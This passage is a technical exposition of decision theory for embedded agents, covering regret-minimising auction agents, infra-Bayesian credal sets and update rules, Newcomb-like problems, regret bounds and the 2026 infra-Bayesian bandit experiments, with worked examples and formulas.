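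Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, so that it can eventually bid again if bad luck leaves it broke. Each hypothesis's total allowance must grow without limit, while the average amount handed out per round to all hypotheses must go to zero. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, hypothesis number $i$ gets $1/(n\,i^2)$ in round $n$. No account can go below zero, so the winning bids can exceed the rewards by at most the total allowance given to all hypotheses. In the example, that total is about 12.3 over the first 1,000 rounds, so the agent overestimates its rewards by at most about 0.012 per round on average.

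The drawback is slow exploration. Suppose the sure-option hypothesis in the π example is first on the list and the one that promises 0.49 is tenth. The tenth hypothesis needs more than 0.4 in its account to win, and accumulating that takes about $10^{17}$ rounds. With an allowance of $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$, it would take only about 430 rounds. But then the limit on average overestimation after a million rounds would be 0.003 instead of 0.00002, because the auction would also give more money to bad hypotheses. Oesterheld told Filan that an agent that tries everything quickly also spends more time on nonsense.

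The auction adds little computation. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to some function $g(t)$, the agent's running time exceeds $g(t)$ by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. The agent can't also run in time proportional to $g(t)$, because some hypothesis within the time limit could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise 1, and the agent would never test it. Oesterheld attributes the slowness of the logical induction algorithm to its search for prices at which the traders' orders balance, whereas an auction only has to find the highest bid.

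Advice is harder to test than beliefs. A market can test an unproven trader by letting it bet a few cents, which barely affects prices. But an agent has to follow advice to test it. If you ignore someone's advice to exercise more, you won't learn whether they were right. A BRIA must therefore occasionally follow hypotheses that have done terribly. Its bad choices never stop, but they make up a shrinking fraction of the total, unlike the constant fraction $\varepsilon$ under forced exploration. If it had to price a coin flip every day, it would settle on one answer in almost every round but still give every other answer infinitely often, whereas a logical inductor's probabilities converge.

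### What BRIAs learn to earn

The simplest theorem is about guaranteed payoffs. If an efficient program can, in each round, identify an option that pays at least $L_t$ and compute $L_t$, then a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of the $L_t$. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises $L_t$, because the reward is never lower than promised. For example, if every round offers a sure 1/3 and a sure 2/3, the agent takes the 1/3 in only a vanishing fraction of rounds. The theorem also implies that Dutch books can't exploit the agent in the long run if it can always decline the bets.

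A second theorem extends this to payoffs that only look random. Payoffs look random with mean $\mu_t$ if no program with the agent's computing power can select in advance an infinite set of rounds in which their average differs from that of the $\mu_t$. If some option always has such payoffs, and an efficient program can compute $\mu_t$, a BRIA's long-run average reward is at least the average of the $\mu_t$. The payoffs must look random to the agent as well as to the hypotheses, because the agent decides when to run the tests. An agent that could predict the digits of π might test the hypothesis promising 0.49 only when the digit was 0, so the rewards in those tests would fall short of 0.49.

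Both theorems describe the limit and put no bound on how long a BRIA takes to get there.

### Predictors and regret

Oesterheld and colleagues also want the theory to work when the environment predicts the agent. They consider a choice between two options. One pays 1/2 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program takes the sure option on this problem and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know which option it would take, and therefore that the other was better, which is a contradiction. A BRIA avoids this because it only needs to estimate the reward for the option it takes. The risky option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent learns to take the sure one.

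Algorithms that minimise regret have difficulty here. In the standard theory of repeated choice, regret compares the agent's reward with what another option contained, with the contents held fixed. An agent that always takes the sure option therefore has a regret of 1/2 per round. An agent can achieve low regret only by randomising in a way the environment cannot predict.

Even then, low regret can mean low reward. In a variant of Newcomb's problem from the same paper, a predictor knows the probability $p$ that the agent will take option 1. It puts $1/4+p/2$ in option 1 and $1/4+3p/4$ in option 2. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 3/4 each time but has a regret of 1/4, because option 2 held 1. An agent that always takes option 2 has no regret but gets only 1/4. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that minimising regret is the wrong goal in this case.

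In Newcomb's problem, BRIAs learn to take only the opaque box if it is full whenever they take it alone. This follows from the theorem on guaranteed payoffs. BRIAs generally agree with evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action by what one should expect on learning that one has taken it. But if the predictor knows how often the agent takes both boxes and can't tell in which rounds it will do so as a test, the agent will find the opaque box full in those rounds and get an extra thousand dollars. It then has evidence for taking both, as in Garrabrant's example with exploration.

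### Games between BRIAs

The same issue arises when two BRIAs repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Each can therefore guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA always gets at least its guaranteed amount in the long run, provided its class of hypotheses includes the simplest ones. Conversely, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than that amount, there are BRIAs whose play converges to a pattern as close to it as one likes.

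In the proof for cooperation, both agents cooperate in most rounds and estimate, say, 0.5. They reserve a small fraction of rounds for tests, in which the testing agent's opponent always defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 1 then earns only 0.2 per test, so its record falls without limit and the agent can justifiably reject it. Unlike players in the familiar results on repeated games, who cooperate because they fear later retaliation, BRIAs care only about the current round.

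The theorem shows that the criterion permits a wide range of behavior. The same construction, which requires the agents to coordinate their tests, also allows two BRIAs to defect against each other 99% of the time. Oesterheld told Filan that a BRIA playing an exact copy of itself will learn to cooperate, because whenever a hypothesis that recommends defecting wins one auction, its twin wins the other. If hypotheses can defect at times unrelated to what happens in the other auction, cooperation breaks down. In Oesterheld's experiments the agents generally learned to defect, although their hypotheses were simple and not designed to coordinate. He was unsure whether cooperation could arise without fine-tuning. The paper leaves open whether the frequencies of play converge to the equilibria of standard game theory.

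### Choices whose effects last

BRIAs maximise only the reward of the current round. If a blue box gives a high reward this round but lowers all rewards for the next thousand rounds, a BRIA should still take it. When a task has separate episodes, one can treat each episode as a single decision about a whole plan. For an agent whose life never restarts, Oesterheld suggested having hypotheses bid on the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, and paying the winner as the rewards arrive. He had not analysed this in detail, but pointed out that a hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan would have to bid less, because another hypothesis might take over halfway through and ruin it.

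*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, which reports joint thinking with Eisenstat, considers selling a whole sequence of actions as one contract. If the owner of a contract can refuse to sell it, a bidder that starts out rich can buy up long plans cheaply and use the income to keep everyone else out. If the owner must sell to anyone who offers more than the original price, sensible bidders can end up bidding too little. Suppose an action leads to a coin flip on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 after heads or 5 after tails. A sensible bidder would pay up to 10 for the contract, but a "hyena" can then force a sale at 11 after heads and stay away after tails. The sensible bidder now gets 11 or 5, an average of 8, so it will not bid more than 8. If another action is worth 9, the agent wrongly chooses that one.

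Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns information the agent would do better to ignore. Each day the agent learns a random bit $b$ that a powerful predictor does not know, and then takes the 5 or the 10. Its utility is

$$U_n=\frac{A_n+100\,b\,q}{1000},$$

where $q$ is the predictor's probability that the agent takes the 5 when $b=0$. An agent that always takes the 10 averages 0.010. One that takes the 5 when $b=0$ and the 10 when $b=1$ averages 0.0575, and before learning the bit, the agent would want to commit to this policy. Once it sees that $b=0$, however, $q$ no longer affects its utility, so it takes the 10.

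A BRIA cannot follow the better policy either. When $b=0$, the hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises 0.010 is always right. When $b=1$ and the predictor expects the better policy, a hypothesis that recommends the 10 and promises nearly 0.110 is reliable too. The agent's estimates would then have to average almost 0.060, more than the 0.0575 it earns. Updateless decision theory recommends the better policy, because an updateless agent chooses its response to each value of the bit by expected utility under the prior. But a logical inductor's early prices are not a prior in this sense, and Garrabrant reported that nobody knew how to combine updateless choice with logical uncertainty.

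## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is true

A BRIA learns which advice earns reward, one round at a time, without a model of its environment. An infra-Bayesian agent does have a model and plans ahead with it, but the model doesn't have to describe the whole environment. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, began publishing the theory in August 2020. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* starts from the failure of realizability. It proposes that an agent too small to describe its environment exactly should learn properties of the environment that are easy to compute, such as "every second bit is 0", and do well whenever the environment has them, whatever the rest of it is like.

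### Hypotheses that leave things open

The reasoner in the earlier coin example lost money because it considered only two possible probabilities of heads, 40% and 70%, when the coin was fair. An infra-Bayesian agent can use the looser hypothesis that the probability of heads on each toss is between 40% and 70%, whatever has happened before. The fair coin satisfies this hypothesis, and so does a series of coins swapped between tosses, as long as each one is within the range.

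The agent assigns no probabilities to the values within the range. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who wrote about "unmeasurable uncertainty" in 1921. A credal set, which is a closed convex set of probability distributions, represents this uncertainty. Closed means the set includes its boundary, here the 40% and 70% coins. Convex means it includes every mixture of its members, since an agent that thinks two distributions are possible should also allow for a random draw between them.

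The agent values a payoff $f$ by its lower expectation, the worst expected value over the credal set $\Psi$:

$$\underline{\mathbb{E}}_{\Psi}[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f].$$

A ticket that pays a dollar on tails has a lower expectation of 30 cents, so the agent refuses to buy it at 55 cents, the price the earlier reasoner kept paying. The same ticket on heads has a lower expectation of 40 cents. Together the two tickets are worth exactly a dollar, more than the 70 cents their separate values add up to, because no single coin is the worst case for both.

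For an agent that acts, a hypothesis is a law, which assigns each policy a credal set of distributions over histories. Laws resemble Kosoy's metalaws but leave out the computations. Kosoy and Appel picture an opponent, Murphy, who looks at the agent's policy and then picks the worst environment the law permits. The agent chooses the policy that does best against Murphy.

An agent usually has several laws and can give them ordinary prior weights. Murphy then chooses within each law, but not between them. If a policy guarantees 0.8 under a law with 99% of the weight and nothing under a law with 1%, its value is 0.792.

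### A small true model of a large world

Diffractor and Vanessa now recommend Brittany Gelb's introductory series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, over their own posts. One part, *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes*, illustrates the idea with a population of Sumatran tigers. The population is either extant or extinct, and each year a conservation group either pays for protection against poachers or does nothing. With protection, the tigers have a 6% chance of dying out that year. Without it, the chance depends on how well connected the groups of tigers are: 20% at 25% connectivity, and 8% at 50%. Connectivity is hard to measure and changes with the supply of prey.

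In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state and action determine a single probability distribution over the next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces that distribution with a credal set. Here, doing nothing leads to extinction with a probability between 8% and 20%, and that probability can vary from year to year.

Suppose extinction costs 100 units and protection costs 10. Over one year, the expected cost is $10+6=16$ with protection and between 8 and 20 without it. An agent that minimizes its worst-case expected cost pays for protection, because 16 is less than 20. A Bayesian who spreads her belief evenly over the range expects doing nothing to cost 14, so she does nothing. To plan over several years, a program can work backwards from the last year, choosing in each state the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost. This is efficient if the program can quickly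 find the worst member of each credal set.

The range comes from merging states. In a fuller model, tigers with 25% connectivity and tigers with 50% connectivity would be separate states with their own probabilities. The small model treats both as "extant" and collects the probabilities of all the merged states into a credal set. The full model always satisfies the small one, so any upper bound on a policy's loss in the small model also holds in the full world. An agent can therefore have a true hypothesis about a world too large for it to describe fully. But the more states it merges, the wider its credal sets become and the weaker the bounds on its loss.

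### Why the agent must remember the branch it did not see

Learning requires a rule for updating on observations. Diffractor and Vanessa use a coin example to show that the obvious rule, conditioning every distribution in the credal set by Bayes' theorem and then taking the worst case, can make an agent abandon a good plan.

An agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, then says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In COPY, the agent gets 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands tails, the agent gets 0.5 whatever the agent says. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

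Saying "tails" after tails helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS, so only the response to heads is in question:

| Response to heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent should plan to say "tails" regardless. Suppose the coin then lands heads. This had probability one half in both environments, so conditioning leaves the agent with the same two environments. In one, "heads" earns 1 and "tails" earns 0, and in the other the payoffs are reversed. Each answer now has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

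The agent has forgotten how much reward each environment offered if the coin landed tails. That branch contributed 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY but only 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it most needed to do well after heads in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent adds these amounts back, it recovers the figures in the table and says "tails". An agent is dynamically consistent if an observation never makes it want to depart from the plan it preferred beforehand. Here, that requires the agent to keep a record of the branch that did not happen.

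### The update rule

The record takes the form of a constant. An affine measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda\ge0$ is a scale and $b\ge0$ is a constant. It gives a payoff $f$ the value

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[f]+b.$$

An infradistribution is a set of affine measures that meets some technical conditions. Its lower expectation is the lowest value that any of these measures gives. A credal set is the special case in which every scale is 1 and every constant is 0.

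Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, state the update in a form that a program can use. Let $L$ be 1 on histories that fit the observation and 0 on all others, and let $g$ be the reward for each complete history. The first step changes every affine measure as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(1-L)\,g]\bigr).$$

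This limits the distribution to the observed branch and moves the expected reward from the other branch into the constant. The second step shifts and rescales the whole set so that a certain reward of 0 has the value 0 and a certain reward of 1 has the value 1. If $V(f)$ is the lowest value of $f$ after the first step, the updated value is

$$\frac{V(f)-V(0)}{V(1)-V(0)}.$$

Suppose the agent has two measures. The first gives the observed event a probability of 0.5 and success after that event a probability of 0.4. The second gives them 0.2 and 0.9. Success is worth 1 and failure 0. The result depends on what the agent would have earned if the event had not happened:

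| | Other branch worth 1 | Other branch worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 1 | $0.5\times0.4+0.5=0.70$ | $0.5\times0.4=0.20$ |
| Measure 2 | $0.2\times0.9+0.8=0.98$ | $0.2\times0.9=0.18$ |
| $V$(success or failure) | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| $V(0)$ | 0.50 | 0 |
| $V(1)$ | 1 | 0.20 |
| Updated value | $0.20/0.50=0.4$ | $0.18/0.20=0.9$ |

If the other branch was worth 1, Murphy could hurt the agent most by bringing about the observed event. The first measure makes that event more likely, so the agent has to guard against that measure, under which its chance of success is 0.4. If the other branch was worth 0, Murphy preferred the event to be rare, so the agent has to guard against the second measure, under which its chance of success is 0.9.

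To test the rule, suppose that once the event has happened, the agent can take a sure 0.6 instead of trying for success. When the other branch is worth 0, planning to take the 0.6 has a worst case of $0.2\times0.6=0.12$ beforehand, and planning to try has a worst case of 0.18, so the agent should try. When the other branch is worth 1, the worst cases are 0.80 for taking the 0.6 and 0.70 for trying, so the agent should take the 0.6. The rule leads to the same choices, because its updated value for trying is 0.9 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Conditioning each measure separately would give 0.4 in both cases, and the agent would always take the 0.6.

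The rule reduces to Bayes' theorem when the agent has only one measure. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that it is equivalent to a rule the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described in other mathematical terms. A Bayesian's beliefs after an observation depend only on her prior and the observation, but, strangely, an infra-Bayesian agent's also depend on its goals and on what it would have done had it observed something else. A credal set is true of the world if it contains the actual distribution. It is less clear what would make an infradistribution with constants true, since it also records utilities.

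### Predictors and one-boxing

In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box depend on the agent's policy, but the environments described so far respond only to actions. Diffractor and Vanessa represent this dependence through Murphy, who sees the policy before picking an environment.

For each policy the predictor might foresee, they add an environment in which the predictor has already foreseen it. If the agent then does something else, it receives an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana. With a perfect predictor, the payoffs are:

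| Agent takes | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| Both boxes | Nirvana | $1,000 |

Murphy picks the environment that is worst for the agent, so it never picks one that leads to Nirvana. In the worst case, taking one box earns a million dollars and taking both earns a thousand, so the agent takes one box. It doesn't have to believe that its choice affects the contents of the box, because Murphy's choice of environment depends on the agent's policy.

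The infinite reward works only if the agent does not randomise, since any chance of contradicting the prediction would make its expected reward infinite. Diffractor and Vanessa therefore treat a random number generator as part of the environment. They consider this more realistic for an embedded agent, whose generator might be biased or visible to others.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism*, another of Gelb's expositions, replaces Nirvana with a logical contradiction. When the agent departs from the prediction, the history stops and its probability disappears, so the total probability falls below 1. The exposition measures performance by losses, and that history adds no loss, so Murphy gains nothing from it.

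The same method handles two problems that the standard decision theories get wrong. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor flips a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts the agent would have paid after heads. A policy of paying averages $4,950, and refusing averages nothing. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, so it behaves like an updateless agent even though it has an update rule.

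In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cause a million dollars of damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict the owner, sends a letter only if what it says is true. The letter says that either there are no termites and the owner will pay 1,000 dollars, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, since for an owner who has received the letter, paying is evidence that there are no termites. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, and loses 10,000 dollars on average. An owner who pays loses 10,990 on average, because they also get the letter, and pay, in the 99% of cases without termites.

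The method fails when the prediction concerns a situation that the agent may never face. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box on seeing it full. The best policy is to take only the second box when it is full. But Murphy can pick the environment in which the predictor expected the agent to take both boxes and so left the second one empty. The agent then never sees a full box, so it never contradicts the prediction, and its worst case is at most 1,000 dollars whatever it would have done with a full box. It can keep expecting an empty box forever.

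Adding a little noise fixes this. If the predictor fills the box 1% of the time even when it foresees the agent taking both, an agent that takes only the full box will eventually contradict Murphy's false prediction. The chance that this has not happened after $n$ episodes is $0.99^n$, which is below 1% by $n=500$. Over many episodes, Murphy does better by predicting correctly, and the best policy becomes optimal again. Gelb's exposition states a more general theorem that the infra-Bayesian agent approaches the best possible result unless some worse policy differs from the best one only in situations that never arise under the worse policy.

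### What such an agent can learn

A class of laws is learnable if there are policies whose regret goes to zero, for every law in the class, as the agent gives more weight to distant rewards. As in the Bayesian theory, if a countable class is learnable, an agent can learn it by optimising for any prior that gives every law positive weight. So if the class includes a law for Newcomb's problem, and the agent faces the problem repeatedly, it must converge to taking one box.

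This does not establish which classes are learnable or how fast. Kosoy answered both questions for a special case in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options with unknown rewards. Here, each hypothesis imposes linear equations on the probabilities of the outcomes. For example, a hypothesis might be that outcome A is twice as likely as outcome B under a certain option, with the probability of a third outcome left unspecified.

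Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend the theory to hypotheses of any form. In each round, the agent picks an action $a$, sees an outcome and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A model $M$ assigns each action a credal set of outcomes, and $f^M(a)$ is the worst expected reward it allows for that action. The regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T(M)=\max_{\theta}\Bigl(T\cdot\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Bigr]\Bigr),$$

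where $\theta$ ranges over all environments that stay within $M$. The environment may change from round to round and may respond to everything the agent has done. The agent has no regret if it earns what $M$ guarantees.

In a hostile environment, a learner is usually judged against the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid this standard because Tian and colleagues showed that, in some robust Markov decision processes, regret measured this way grows exponentially with episode length.

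**Earning or learning.** Appel and Kosoy's bounds rely on the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021 for ordinary hypotheses. Suppose the agent has an estimate $\overline M$ of what each action leads to, but another model $M$ may be true and may guarantee a higher reward. A good choice of actions either earns nearly what $M$ guarantees or produces outcomes that help to tell $M$ from $\overline M$. With an exchange rate $\gamma$ between reward and information, the coefficient is

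$$\mathrm{dec}_{\gamma}(\overline M)=\min_{p}\max_{M}\Bigl(\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\bigl[f^{\overline M}(a)\bigr]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim p}\bigl[D^2(\overline M(a)\to M(a))\bigr]\Bigr).$$

The agent picks the probabilities $p$ of taking each action. The first two terms are the reward it gives up if $M$ is true, and the last is the information it gains. $D$ is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, between the estimate and the nearest distribution that $M$ allows. If the estimate is in $M$'s credal set, the distance is zero, because no outcome the estimate predicts would count against $M$.

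To turn this into a bound, Appel and Kosoy choose the best exchange rate for a given level of accuracy $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}(\overline M)=\min_{\gamma>0}\bigl(\max(\mathrm{dec}_{\gamma}(\overline M),0)+\gamma\varepsilon^2\bigr).$$

Let $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ be the largest value this can take for any estimate. The regret is then at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

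Here $\beta$ limits the total inaccuracy of the agent's estimates, and $\alpha$ limits the total amount by which they overestimate rewards. Each limit holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The estimates come from a prediction market. Appel and Kosoy cite logical induction as one inspiration for it. Each model has a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's estimates stray from it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes, so no bettor can keep profiting for long. An additional, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the market overestimates rewards. The market needs this bettor because an estimate can agree with a true model and still be too high. If a model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 and the real reward is 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 never conflicts with the model.

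For a finite class of models, $\beta$ is at most $\ln(2\times\text{number of models}/\delta)$. If $\delta$ is 1%, the bound is 12.2 for a thousand models and 19.1 for a million, so adding models requires little extra data. Bayesian updating has nearly the same bound when one of its hypotheses is true.

Ignoring estimation error, regret grows like $\sqrt T$ if $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and at most like $T^{3/4}$ if it shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$. In the second case, Appel and Kosoy's lower bound is only $\sqrt T$, so the exact rate is unknown. They also prove that if $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$, no algorithm can keep regret below $T^\alpha$ for any fixed $\alpha < 1$.

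**Two applications.** Up to logarithmic factors, the new bounds compare with the previous best as follows:

| Problem | Earlier bound | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits with linear hypotheses | $Z^2\,(1/s+1)\,R\sqrt{WT}$ | $Z\,(1/s+1)\,R\sqrt{WT}$ |
| Robust Markov decision processes | $H^2\,(SAT^2)^{1/3}$ | $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$ |

For the bandits, $Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and $W$ is the number of equations that each hypothesis imposes. $R$ and $s$ describe the geometry of the equations, and the bound gets worse as $s$ approaches zero. The bound doesn't depend on the number of options or outcomes. The improvement from $Z^2$ in Kosoy's earlier bound to $Z$ gives the same dependence on dimension as for ordinary linear bandits.

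For robust Markov decision processes, such as the tiger model, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode and $T$ the number of episodes. The earlier bound is from Tian and colleagues. One of its factors of $H$ comes from letting the rewards in an episode total as much as $H$, whereas Appel and Kosoy in effect limit the total to 1.

These guarantees become useful only after many episodes. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound exceeds the largest possible regret for about the first 500,000 episodes. On the same scale of rewards, it improves on the earlier bound only after about 50 million episodes. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient, unlike Tian and colleagues'. Nobody knows whether an efficient algorithm can achieve regret proportional to $\sqrt T$.

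The bounds also assume that each round or episode starts afresh, so the agent can always try again. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* explains why permanent mistakes, or traps, are a separate problem. Suppose one of two actions leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever, and the agent can find out which is which only by choosing. No agent can have low regret in both possible worlds, and making the hypotheses less precise doesn't help.

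### Is worst-case choice too timid?

An agent that always plans for the worst case may miss good opportunities. Suppose option B pays a sure 0.4, and the agent's only hypothesis about option A is that its expected reward is at least 0.3. The agent takes B. Even if it could see A paying 0.8 every time, it would keep taking B, because its hypothesis allows A to pay only 0.3 as soon as the agent switches.

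Appel and Kosoy's definition of regret addresses this objection. A class usually includes many models, and several can be true at once. If A pays 0.8, the model "A pays at least 0.7" is also true. An agent with low regret for every model in the class must therefore earn at least about 0.7 on average, which it can do only by switching to A. In general, its long-run average reward comes close to or exceeds the best guarantee of any true model. Diffractor and Vanessa point out that the agent can do better than its guarantee when the environment isn't hostile.

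This is a good answer for an agent that faces the same choice many times and has a rich class of models. It doesn't help with a single choice, when the agent has had no chance to learn which of its more optimistic models are true. It also requires those models to hold in every round. If A pays 0.8 except in every hundredth round, when it pays nothing, "A pays at least 0.7" is false. Unless the class contains a model that allows for the exceptions, the guarantee falls back to 0.4, even though A pays almost twice that on average. In Aryal and colleagues' experiments, their agent's caution made it do much worse than Bayesian agents in a mostly safe environment.

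### The other route: reflective oracles

One can also try to keep realizability by finding hypotheses that contain the agent, but this is difficult. For example, if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob is simulating her, the simulation never ends.

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that avoids the loop. It answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the oracle itself. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer is wrong. Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used such oracles to define a class of environments that includes agents reasoning about that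 same class, so each agent has a grain of truth about the others.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* objects that there are many reflective oracles and that the result requires all the agents to use the same one. Somebody would have to coordinate their designs in advance.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach. The team, mostly from Google, includes Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI. AIXI has hypotheses about its environment but treats its own actions as free choices. The new agents have hypotheses about whole universes that contain them, so they also predict their own actions. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, their predictions converge to the truth, even when other agents are learning at the same time. To meet that condition, Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles and a prior over a class that includes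 every computable universe, with more weight on simpler ones.

Because an agent's hypotheses cover both itself and others, its own choice can be evidence about what the others will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. The prior favors such reasoning more generally, because a universe with several similar agents has a shorter description than one whose agents all differ. Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria for games between agents of this kind and prove that agents with a grain of truth converge, in an approximate sense, to one of these equilibria.

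Meulemans and colleagues' agent has a complete and correct hypothesis about its universe, including itself, but needs an oracle that no ordinary computer can provide. An infra-Bayesian agent can use a small, incomplete hypothesis, though it must then choose for the worst case in whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified.

They may also recommend different choices. Meulemans and colleagues' agents follow evidential decision theory, which recommends paying in XOR blackmail, while the infra-Bayesian agent refuses. Kosoy's objection to a shared oracle matters less for copies of a single AI system, which might plausibly share one, than for agents that different people built independently, which would have no reason to.

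## The first working infra-Bayesian agent: the 2026 experiments

For almost six years, infra-Bayesianism had no working program. The *Infra-Bayesianism* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of the theory appeared, lists dozens of posts with proofs and explanations, but none of their titles mentions a working agent. In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation. Twelve of them were mentees of Paul Rapoport in SPAR, a programme that pairs newer researchers with mentors. SPAR's listing gave the project's goal as an agent that "converges to optimal policies on Newcomb-like problems".

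The agent they built handles simpler problems, in which it repeatedly makes the same kind of choice. Each choice has a few possible outcomes and doesn't change the options in the next round.

### A finite list in place of an infinite set

The belief state of an infra-Bayesian agent is usually an infinite set of affine measures, each a scaled probability distribution with an added constant. A program can't store such a set, but it only needs to find the lowest value in it. For the earlier coin, whose chance of heads is between 40% and 70%, the value of a bet on the next toss changes linearly with the chance of heads, so the lowest value is always at 40% or 70%. The program can therefore store only the 40% coin and the 70% coin.

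The same reasoning works for any infradistribution. The program can discard a measure if another measure in the set gives no higher value for any payoff. It can also discard any mixture of other measures in the set, because the value of a mixture is never below the lowest value among the measures mixed. The remaining measures are the extremal minimal points, which describe the set in the way that corners describe a polygon. The first step of the update rule maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners. The program updates each stored point, and the list never gets longer.

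Aryal and colleagues build every belief state from single measures, which they combine in two ways. A classical mixture averages its components with prior weights, as a Bayesian would. A Knightian mixture pools its components without weights, so the worst case can come from any of them. Either kind of mixture can contain the other.

The program also needs a short record of the past. In a bandit problem, it is enough to know how often the agent has pulled each "arm" (chosen each option), $N$, and how often the arm paid, $R$. If the agent gives weight $c_i$ to the hypothesis that an arm pays with probability $p_i$, the probability of a particular sequence of results is

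$$\sum_i c_i\,p_i^{R}\,(1-p_i)^{N-R}.$$

For example, if payout probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 start with equal weight, seven payouts in ten pulls make the odds about 30 to 1 in favor of 0.7, regardless of the order of the payouts.

The agent considers a list of candidate policies, which may be randomized, such as "pull the first arm 30% of the time". It calculates each policy's lowest expected reward over the stored points, picks the policy for which this is highest and draws an action from it. The environment receives both the action and the policy, so a simulated predictor can respond to the policy itself. The agent then updates on what it observes.

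### Two bandits

To check their code, Aryal and colleagues first gave a Bayesian agent and an infra-Bayesian agent the same hypotheses about two arms, with the same uniform prior. The infra-Bayesian agent stored the hypotheses and prior as a single affine measure, so it had no worst case to search for. They ran both agents in four environments, which differed in how much better the second arm was. With the same random numbers, the two agents made exactly the same choices and had exactly the same regret. The theory predicts this, since the update rule reduces to Bayes' theorem for a single measure.

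In the second experiment, each arm's chance of a payout can change every round, and an adversary may be choosing it. The agent knows only that the first arm's chance lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second arm's between 0.4 and 0.8. The worst case is 0.3 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second.

A Bayesian needs a prior over the possible pairs of chances. Aryal and colleagues used Bayesian agents that were each certain of one extreme combination. The first arm is better in only one of the four combinations, where its chance is 0.7 and the second arm's is 0.4. A Bayesian agent certain of that combination always pulls the first arm, because no observation can change a belief held with certainty. If the chances are really 0.3 and 0.8, the agent loses 0.5 a round compared with pulling the better arm. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most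 0.3 a round, which happens when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4.

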